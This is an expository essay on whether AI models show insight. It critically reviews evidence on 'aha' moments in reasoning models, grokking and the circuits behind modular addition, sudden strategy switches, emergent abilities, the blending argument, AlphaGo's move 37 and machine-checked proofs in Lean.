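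In the R1-type models, easy and hard problems produced clearly different activity in early layers, and the difference faded in later layers, whereas in ordinary models it became clearer. Yang and colleagues conclude that an "aha moment" helps a model by making hard problems seem simpler. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two groups of models differ in all of their additional training. They also apply the label "aha" to a whole model, so the comparison can't show that anything changed inside the model when it wrote "wait".

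### Counting changes of approach

The largest attempt to test whether such moments help is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They trained three public models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights with the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek developed. They trained the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues, and sliding-block puzzles where the solver has to free a car from a crowded grid. They trained the two larger models only on mathematics. At regular intervals they saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, and had it attempt each test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which produced more than a million solutions.

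They counted a solution as containing a shift if it had an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", and really changed its earlier approach or conclusion. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the change was real, and recorded no shift in doubtful cases. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges on 18 of 20 examples. But pairs of human judges agreed with each other only about 70 per cent of the time, so the line between a shift and a minor correction isn't clear even to people.

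Shifts appeared in 6.31 per cent of solutions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57 per cent of solutions with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44 per cent of those without one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are generally harmful, but the pattern is more complicated when each task is considered separately.

| Task (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Solutions with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without a shift |
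|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Sliding blocks | 14.32% | about 0% | about 0% |

About 83 per cent of the solutions with a shift came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed its approach. The puzzles therefore pull down the pooled accuracy of solutions with a shift far more than that of the others. Without them, pooled accuracy would be about 15 per cent for solutions with a shift and 28 per cent for the others, a gap that is still substantial but much smaller in relative terms.

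In crosswords, the solutions with shifts were right more often, but mostly at low temperatures, and after allowing for differences between clues the advantage shrank to about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Of the three tasks, crosswords are the closest to the psychologists' insight problems, because the solver has to stop reading the clue in the obvious way. For example, "Shoe liner at home on fish" gives INSOLE, from "in" (at home) and "sole" (a fish).

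In mathematics, the gap of 18 points fell to about 8 after the researchers controlled for the problem being solved. More than half of the gap therefore seems to arise because models change their approach more often on problems they are likely to get wrong anyway. The rest doesn't show that shifts do harm either, because a model may shift only after it has already gone wrong. Suppose a model goes wrong early in 20 of 100 attempts at one problem, changes its approach in all 20, and corrects five. If the other 80 attempts are right, the model succeeds in 25 per cent of attempts with a shift and 100 per cent of those without, although no shift made anything worse. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to return to the point just before it and compare continuations with and without the change.

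Some of the shifts may also be the model following instructions in its prompt. The crossword prompt included an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and the mathematics prompt included one to repeat the steps if the model spotted an error.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself on mathematics. In their main text, they say that it shifted in 0.00 to 0.25 per cent of solutions, depending on temperature. Their detailed table for the same experiment gives 4.70 to 5.17 per cent. Whichever is right, the test may not represent R1 well. It solved little more than half of the problems, while DeepSeek reported about 97 per cent on the same set. The mathematics prompt told models to write no more than 750 tokens, which is much less than R1 usually writes. If R1 obeyed, it had little room to reconsider, and if it didn't, the detector missed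 any later shifts, because it read only the first 4,096 characters.

### A formal definition of an "aha" moment

Since many shifts are trivial, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also define a stricter event. An "aha" moment occurs for a problem at checkpoint $k$ if, at every earlier checkpoint $i$,

$$P_i(\text{right}) < \delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(\text{shift}) < \delta_2,$$

and at checkpoint $k$ itself

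$$P_k(\text{right} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{right}) > \delta_3.$$

Earlier versions of the model must have failed on the problem and rarely changed approach, and solutions with a shift must now do better than solutions in general. The standard value for each threshold is 0.125, so with eight attempts per problem, no earlier attempt can have been right or contained a shift.

One of their published examples does look like insight. The problem is to find the smallest value of $1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d$ when the four numbers are positive and add up to 1. The model tries an approach that makes the expression infinite, abandons it, and uses a standard inequality about averages to reach the correct answer, 64. But of the eight attempts, only this one contained a shift, and only this one was right. Accuracy was 100% among attempts with a shift and 12.5% overall, so the measured gain of 87.5 percentage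 points comes from a single solution that could have been lucky. Another example appears to contain a grading error. The right answer is 27, but the only attempt with a shift gave −1/27 and was still counted as correct.

The formal detector found such events in only 1.79 per cent of samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it can't have applied the whole definition. The definition requires solutions with a shift to do better than average, so at least one of the eight attempts behind each event must be right, and at least 12.5 per cent of the flagged solutions should be correct. The reported figure is only about 2 per cent in mathematics and close to zero in crosswords. Applying the missing condition would make the events even rarer, which supports the claim that they are uncommon. Because the detector left that condition out, the low accuracy of the flagged solutions is no evidence about moments that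 meet the definition.

A deeper problem with the definition as a test of insight is that it compares versions of a model at different stages of training, while a person who solves the candle problem goes from impasse to solution within one attempt. The definition would exclude a case where the model got stuck, restructured the problem and immediately solved it, if an earlier checkpoint had also solved that problem. It also can't show whether a fully trained model restructured a new problem while working on it. It picks out something closer to the abrupt changes of strategy that people and networks can show over a long period of practice.

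### Asking a model to think again

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran Qwen2.5-1.5B a second time on each problem, with a sentence added: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. In crosswords the gain was less than half a point, and in the sliding-block puzzles it was almost nothing.

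The gain in mathematics was largest where the model was least certain of its next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of cases, accuracy rose from 19.7 to 35.1 per cent, and in the rest from 35.9 to 41.8. But the most uncertain cases also had more wrong answers to correct. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy on the second run, although it had mattered in a smaller test on 500 problems.

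Results also varied among the larger models, with the same instruction raising the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by about 6 points and lowering that of Llama 3.1 8B by about 4. The three other wordings tried on Qwen2.5-1.5B all stated that the model's reasoning was or might be wrong, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the request to reconsider and how much from having a second attempt. A second run with a neutral sentence would help separate the two effects.

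Even if the request helps, the process isn't much like insight, because someone else decides that the first approach needs another look, whereas people who have an insight find their own way out of the impasse. The result is more useful as evidence that these models can often solve a problem that they get wrong the first time.

### A maze solution that appears all at once

The most dramatic claim of sudden insight comes from a model that uses no words. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a transformer on a million pairs of pictures, each showing a maze without and with its solution marked in red. During training, the network sees a mixture of the two pictures,

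$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

where $x_0$ is the unsolved maze, $x_1$ is the solved one, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. It learns to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$. To solve a new maze, the program starts from the unsolved picture and adds the predicted difference in small steps until $t$ reaches 1.

Medeiros followed 20 mazes through 50 steps and measured how much of the correct path was visible in the picture. None of it was visible up to $t$ = 0.68, about 25 per cent was visible at 0.70, and 99.6 per cent was visible at 0.72. The timing was identical for all 20 mazes, and the beginning, middle and end of the path appeared together. He compares this with a "eureka" moment that follows a long period of hidden work.

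The measure could easily create this jump by itself. A white pixel has full red, green and blue, and a red pixel has only red. If the network moves the picture steadily towards the solution, green and blue on the path fall in proportion to $1-t$. Medeiros does not state how red a pixel has to be to count as part of the path. If the limit is 0.3 of full green and blue, the path pixels reach it at $t$ = 0.70, where small errors put some below the limit and others above it. One step later, green and blue are at 0.28, and nearly all of the path counts. The same rule would explain why the path appears at the same time in every maze, and why it appears all at once. The apparent width of the transition, 0.02, is the size of one step.

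Other results in the same paper point to gradual change. Medeiros reports a faint pink colour along the path before $t$ = 0.3, which a count of clearly red pixels would miss. The model's path also overlapped the correct one almost as much with five steps (96.9 per cent) as with 100 (97.3 per cent). With five steps, the network makes predictions at $t$ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If it did not find the path until around 0.7, only the last prediction could add red, and the path would end up about a fifth of the way from white to red.

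This is like the payment network, whose score rises steadily while its answer flips at a threshold. A better test would take the network's predicted difference at each step, add the remaining amount to the picture all at once, and check which path appears. This would show which path the network is moving towards instead of how far the colour has changed. Given the results with five steps, it would probably reveal most of the path well before $t = 0.7$.

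## Sudden learning during training

The measure probably created the jump in the maze solver, whose weights stayed fixed. Jumps during training, while the weights are changing, are harder to dismiss. The best-known example is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022) after training small transformers to fill in tables.

### Learning a table before learning its rule

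Each table gives the result of combining two symbols, like a multiplication table. The most striking example uses division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder, just as three hours after 10 on a clock is 1. Dividing 1 by 2 modulo 97 gives 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received each number as a separate symbol without digits, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

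Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 updates to its weights. Its accuracy on the unseen half stayed near chance until about 100,000 updates, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Between about 100 and 100,000 updates, its loss on the unseen equations went up. Engineers often stop training when that loss rises, which here would have prevented the later improvement.

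The rise in this run was late but not especially quick, since it took most of the million updates. It looks abrupt on a logarithmic scale, where the last 900,000 updates take up as much space as the 900 between 100 and 1,000.

The delay depended on the amount of training data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, a 1 per cent cut in the training data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent when the network trained on only about a quarter of the table. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose together. For one complicated operation, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95 per cent of its table.

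### Addition on a circle

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a network learns in the long interval between fitting its training data and generalising. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly, but took around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to get nearly all the others right.

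The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and compares the total with the angle of each possible answer. If $p$ is the modulus, the score of candidate $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Each $k$ is a frequency, which sets how far one step goes around the circle, and $\alpha_k$ is the importance of that frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest possible score from every frequency.

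For example, if $p$ = 5, $a$ = 3, $b$ = 4 and the only frequency is $k$ = 1, with an importance of 1, each step is 72 degrees. So 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. These add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144, which is the angle for 2. Candidate 2 scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.31, and candidates 0 and 4 score −0.81. The answer is the candidate with the highest score, 2, which is the remainder when 3 + 4 = 7 is divided by 5.

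The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B.$$

For 216 and 288 degrees, the formula gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95), which is −0.81, the cosine of 144 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate.

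With a modulus of 113, a single frequency doesn't clearly separate the candidates. At $k$ = 14, a candidate 8 above the right answer scores 0.998, because 8 steps at this frequency fall just short of a full turn. At $k$ = 35, the same candidate scores −0.99. The trained network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high at all of them.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and accuracy did not change. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found a version of this method, the Clock algorithm,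 in GPT-J.

### What grows before the jump

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the scores, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, so it rises as the network stops depending on memorised answers. Training went through three phases.

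| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built the circular method during the middle phase, when its losses on both training pairs and unseen pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement came later, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

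A network's answer could change suddenly even if the processes behind it change gradually. Suppose that, on one unseen pair, the circular method puts the right answer 2 points ahead of a wrong one, but leftovers from memorisation favour the wrong one by 5 points, so the network answers wrongly. If the 2-point lead slowly grows to 4 and the 5-point lead slowly shrinks to 3, the network switches to the right answer.

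Weight decay pushes a network to discard memorised answers. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a method that fits the data with smaller weights tends to dominate in the long run. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and others used this idea to predict two effects that they then observed: ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalise when further training uses much less data, and semi-grokking, in which it generalises late but only partly. These predictions support the account more strongly than explaining one run after the event would.

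Weight decay may not be the only cause, however. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on this task didn't grok without weight decay or some other constraint on the weights, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took a million updates.

Restricted and excluded loss also have limits as evidence of smooth progress. Calculating them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses, so they could not have predicted the jump. Restricted loss also falls at a noticeably different rate once the jump begins. There is good evidence that the method existed long before the jump, but this doesn't show that it grew steadily.

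*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. This reasonably describes the beginning and end of training, but for thousands of epochs in between, the network contained both a memorised table and a working method, so we can't tell from the description when the transition took place.

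### Two ways to add on a circle

Two networks can give the same answers but combine the angles differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the Clock algorithm, while others used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle and checks which slice the midpoint falls in.

A clock face shows how this works. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so a midpoint anywhere on the line from 3 to 9 means the answer is 6. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair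 adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

This weakness makes it possible to tell the methods apart. For each frequency, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|,$$

which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. In the example with $p$ = 5, the Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 and only 0.31 for 0 + 2.

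Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in networks whose attention always treated both numbers equally. When they reduced one of these networks to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three circles.

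The researchers then varied how much freedom the attention had. Networks tended to use the Pizza algorithm when attention had little freedom and the Clock algorithm when it had more, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. This is probably because the Clock algorithm has to multiply two numbers, which attention can do, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which hidden units with a cut-off at 0 compute easily. Every network in this comparison got all the unseen sums right, so accuracy did not reveal the boundary.

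Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze in detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They studied all the units involved in each representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that networks with fixed and ordinary attention implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single abstract algorithm. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. The Clock and the Pizza are one method if it is described as "put the numbers on circles and look for the candidate that lines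 up", but a description that predicts which sums are difficult for a network has to account for the distance between the numbers.

### A late circuit for chaining two facts

Grokking also occurs in latent reasoning. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a network and followed it throughout its training. The network was as deep as the standard one that Zhang and colleagues later used, and it was trained on the same numbers of invented facts and two-fact questions.

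After about 14,000 updates, the network got more than 99 per cent of its training questions right, but its accuracy on new chains was at most 9.2 per cent. It became almost perfect on new chains after about 50 times as many updates. But on chains made entirely from facts it had learned individually, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million updates.

Wang and colleagues swapped activity between runs in copies of the network from different points in training to see what had changed inside it. When the late improvement began, the linking entity was already readable at layer 5 but had very little effect on the answer. Its influence grew gradually as accuracy on new chains rose. The network had probably been answering the training questions from memory, and the second step, from the linking entity to the answer, formed in the upper layers only later. Someone using only the logit lens could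 have concluded too early that the network was chaining facts.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each method has to store. A network that memorises everything has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 chained ones. A network that chains facts has to store the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of some of them in its upper layers, at most 80,000 items. The saving grows with the number of chained facts per single fact. When the researchers raised this ratio from 7.2 to 18, accuracy on new chains reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting its training data, so the long delay disappeared. Increasing the number of facts without changing the ratio did not have this effect.

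The same explanation accounts for the failure, because a fact that never ended a chain in training gets no second copy. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found. When the task was instead to compare the attributes of two entities, Wang and colleagues' network did generalise to facts it had learned only on their own. This is probably because neither lookup needs the other's result, so the network can do both in the same layers.

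### Abrupt switches in people and in small networks

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) compared sudden learning in networks and people in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*. They had 99 people watch moving dots and press one of two keys according to the dots' direction. On the hardest trials, where most dots moved at random, people were right only 60 to 63 per cent of the time. After 400 trials, the colour of the dots began to indicate the right key, but nobody told the participants.

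The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch as sudden if the curve was steeper than any in a control group for whom colour never became useful. Of the 99 people, 49 switched suddenly, on average 130 trials after colour became useful. Afterwards, 39 of these 49 said they had used colour. Eighteen of the other 50 also said so, and they may have learned more gradually.

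Löwe and colleagues then gave a simplified version of the task to 99 networks, each with just two inputs, motion ($x_m$) and colour ($x_c$). The sign of the output determines the answer:

$$\text{output} = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \text{noise}.$$

Each input has a weight $w$ and a gate $g$, and gradient descent adjusts both after every trial. A penalty called L1 regularisation pushes the gates, but not the weights, towards zero by a constant amount at each update. The updates also include random noise. With this design, 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials.

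While colour is useless, the penalty keeps the colour gate almost closed, so the colour weight has no visible effect on the answers. Noise can still make that weight drift, and the drift made some networks readier to learn about colour. Just as colour became useful, the average size of the weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge", but the term overstates it, because colour had predicted nothing while the difference developed.

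Under the update formulas, the colour gate opens only if the product of the colour input, the colour weight and the output error exceeds the strength of the penalty. With the study's values of 0.22 for the input and 0.07 for the penalty, a weight of 1.2 opens the gate when the output falls short of its target by more than about 0.27, while a weight of 0.4 requires a shortfall of about 0.8. Once the gate starts to open, the weight grows faster, which opens the gate faster, so gradual learning produces a rapid change.

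Experiments that varied the settings support this account. Giving every network the weights typical of the ones that switched raised the proportion of sudden switches from 46.5 to 70.7 per cent. No network switched suddenly without noise in the updates, and all of them did when there was more noise than usual. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. With no penalty, or with one that shrinks each gate in proportion to its size, the networks learned to use colour sooner and did better on the task, but they no longer matched the human pattern, in which only some individuals switch and the delay before switching varies.

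Löwe and colleagues infer that the behavioural signs of insight don't require a special process, which fits Weisberg's view of human insight. They make no claim about the feeling of insight, and say that present-day machines lack the awareness needed for an "aha" moment. The comparison shows that gradual learning can produce such behaviour, but not that people learn this way. The researchers had matched the networks to people's accuracy before the switch and to their average learning speed. The participants, unlike people working on the candle problem, didn't know there was anything to find, so the delay only loosely resembles an impasse.

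The switch nonetheless changed how these networks reached their answers. By the end, the average colour gate in the networks that switched had grown from almost 0 to 0.7, and the motion gate had shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2.

### Jumps that come from the measure

Claims of sudden ability in language models are usually based on comparing models of different sizes, not stages of one model's training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models alone would not predict it.

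In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability $q$, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right, so the chance of credit is $q^{10}$. If $q$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 in successively larger models, the score goes from 0.6 to 11 to 60 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the models improved steadily at producing each token. Nanda and colleagues note that Wei's group itself found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, even on benchmarks where scores jump.

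This argument explains many reported jumps but not grokking. Loss is a continuous measure, and in the modular addition network the loss on unseen pairs also dropped suddenly, after thousands of epochs with little change. In Power and colleagues' run, it rose before it fell. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. In some cases, otherwise identical training runs fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

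Averaging can also make sudden learning look gradual, because many networks that each improve suddenly may do so at different times. The same could happen within one large model that learns many separate skills. Zhong and colleagues mention a hypothesis of this kind, that a model's abilities come from a long series of circuits that each form separately.

A smooth measure is useful only if it relates to what people care about. An answer with nine of its ten digits correct is still wrong, so a test that gives no partial credit may be a fair measure of usefulness, but it is a poor guide to when the underlying skill began to develop.

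### Grokking in larger models

Grokking matters for large models because developers are running out of high-quality human text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training a model for much longer on the same data might move it from memorising to general rules. The experiments with small networks give some reason for caution, because most facts don't follow a short rule as sums do, and even very long training did not teach Wang and colleagues' network to chain facts it had learned separately.

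Developers could change the ratio of chained questions to single facts. In 2025, Abramov and others added training data to try to bring about grokking on questions that chain real facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time a network needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise. If memorising takes longer, there will be no visible delay before the network generalises. This may be common in language models, which see much of their training text only a few times.

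*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for grokking in the main stage of a language model's training and proposes a way to monitor it without a separate test. This would be useful because a large model learns many things at once, and no one knows in advance which test would reveal the next jump. The measures used for modular addition wouldn't work here because they depend on five frequencies specific to one small network. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines whether the circuits formed through grokking transfer to other uses, which helps determine whether the extra training is worthwhile.

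### Whether a jump in accuracy marks a jump in mechanism

A late jump can occur in models too simple to discover a new procedure. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. The model follows this procedure before and after the jump, and only the weights differ. The researchers also caused grokking on tables like Power's by adding irrelevant inputs.

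The delay also depends on how training begins. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes it to a mismatch in how the losses on seen and unseen data vary with the overall size of the weights. By controlling that size at the start, researchers can produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and remove it from arithmetic tasks. This means a network can learn to generalise with or without a sudden jump.

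A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network's mechanism changed suddenly. In modular addition, the new method had been forming for thousands of epochs before accuracy rose. In the chained facts, the causal link to the answer strengthened gradually as accuracy improved. The Clock and Pizza networks reach the same final accuracy with different mechanisms, or at least different ways of combining numbers. Löwe and colleagues' networks come closest to a sudden change of mechanism, since a different input came to determine the answer within a short time, but the same rule for small updates applied throughout.

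To find out when a network's mechanism changed, researchers have to test the mechanism itself at many points in training. Wang and colleagues did this by repeating the same swap on successive saved copies of one network. No comparable record exists for the training of a leading language model.

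## Whether a statistical model can have an insight

Someone can accept that a network's mechanism changes during training, sometimes quickly, and still deny that a network ever has an insight. The argument is usually that training fits a model to predict data, that such a model can only reproduce or blend its training data, and that an insight requires a new way of seeing a problem.

The best-known source for this view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to what they mean. The paper is about meaning and the social costs of large models, so the claim about insight extends its argument.

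A narrower version of this complaint comes from mathematics, where AI systems have recently solved many open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of these problems were obscure and that their solutions were "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". Thomas Bloom has seen many of these solutions because he runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He thinks the complaint doesn't apply to all of them, since three of them settled problems that were famous in their fields.

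### Fitting and blending

The premise about training is true but incomplete. A language model first learns to predict text, but developers may then reward it for correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This training favours whatever produces correct answers, whether or not anyone has written it before. The sceptic can fairly reply that a reward only strengthens answers the model already gives occasionally, so most of the argument depends on the claim about blending.

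Taken literally, that claim is false even for very simple models. A straight line fitted to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) predicts 200 for an input of 100, although no average of 2, 4 and 6, however weighted, is more than 6. The prediction is good only if the true relation stays straight. The network that learned to add on a circle also correctly answered nearly 9,000 sums that were not in its training data.

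*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests the claim on two language models using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's probability for an answer would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. The researchers ranked a sample of training documents by their influence on factual questions, which a model can answer only by retrieving something it has stored, and on reasoning questions, which require a procedure.

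Documents that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question tended to influence its answers to others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. If the model were blending texts that contain the answers, each question should have its own set of influential documents. On average, the models also relied less on individual documents for reasoning than for facts, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. For reasoning, the influence varied less from one document to another, especially in the larger model, which has 35 billion weights.

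Influence functions give estimates, and the researchers ranked only a sample of the training data, so a document outside that sample could contain an answer. The result is still good evidence that models learn procedures and apply them to new cases. It is weak evidence of insight, because a student can apply a textbook method to new numbers without having an insight.

Sceptics can still make the weaker claim that everything a model produces combines things it learned in training. This is probably true, but it is also true of people. Someone who solves the candle problem already knew that a box can hold things up. Only the connection between that fact and the problem is new. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and psychologists' insight problems require only the first kind.

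So the argument relies on two different meanings of "blend". Models do more than blend if the word means mixing stored answers, and blending is compatible with insight if it means combining what one has learned. Whether models have insights then depends on which combinations they find and how they find them.

### How checking makes rare ideas useful

A model that assigns probabilities to continuations gives some probability to unusual ones. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at a problem contains the right idea. The chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts contains it is

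$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

On average, five of the attempts will contain it. The method only works if someone or something can tell those five from the other 4,995. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad idea in 100 will pass about 50 bad ideas along with the five good ones, so an accepted idea will be right about one time in eleven.

Checking partial results saves far more work. If a solution has three steps and the model finds each with probability 1/10, a complete attempt succeeds one time in 1,000. If a program can check each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 30 in all.

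The model must supply more than random guesses for the search to succeed. A random typist with 27 keys has more than $10^{71}$ equally likely ways to type 50 characters, and no amount of checking will make that search succeed. Sampling works only if training has already raised the probability of the good idea to something like one in thousands. If the model gives the idea a probability of one in a billion, a run of 5,000 attempts will include it about once in 200,000 runs.

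### Move 37

A famous example of a rare idea from a machine is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever play, and one commentator at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo included a network trained on human games to predict the next move. According to David Silver, who led the project, this network estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would choose that move.

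A program that drew its moves from this network would almost never have played it. AlphaGo instead simulated many possible continuations and, at each point, explored the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

$Q$ is the average result so far of continuations that begin with the move, where 1 is a certain win and −1 is a certain loss. $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of continuations simulated so far, $n$ is how many of them began with the move, and $c$ is a constant.

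Suppose $c$ is 5 and the program has simulated a million continuations. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.5. A move with a probability of 0.4 that has taken up nearly all of the simulations gets a bonus of only about 0.002. So the program eventually tries the unlikely move, and whether it keeps exploring that move depends on the results.

AlphaGo evaluated those results partly by playing simulated games to the end, and partly with a network trained to predict winners from games the program had played against itself. No human had played those training games, so move 37 is poor support for the claim that a fitted model can only blend human examples. The prediction of human moves contributed little more than a tiny probability for move 37. The search tried the move, and the evaluation of positions identified it as good, so if there was an insight,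 it was mostly in the evaluation.

Mathematics is different, because a program that checks finished proofs cannot assess whether an unfinished one is promising. The model has to supply that judgment as well as the ideas.

### Finding a result and defending it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a person finds a result (the context of discovery) from how they present and defend it to others (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. The daydream is part of the context of discovery and has no bearing on whether the molecule is a ring.

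An insight is a kind of discovery, so a correct proof doesn't show that whoever found it had an insight. Finding a proof mechanically also doesn't make it any less correct.

The separation is unusually clear in AI mathematics in 2026, because a program can check the justification. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

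The justification people can read may still differ from the one the machine checked. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, together with Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

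Neither version shows how the models found the answer. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model working with some independence, spent 88 hours on it, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Lean can't settle such a dispute, because it checks only whether the steps follow.

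### Open problems under fixed conditions

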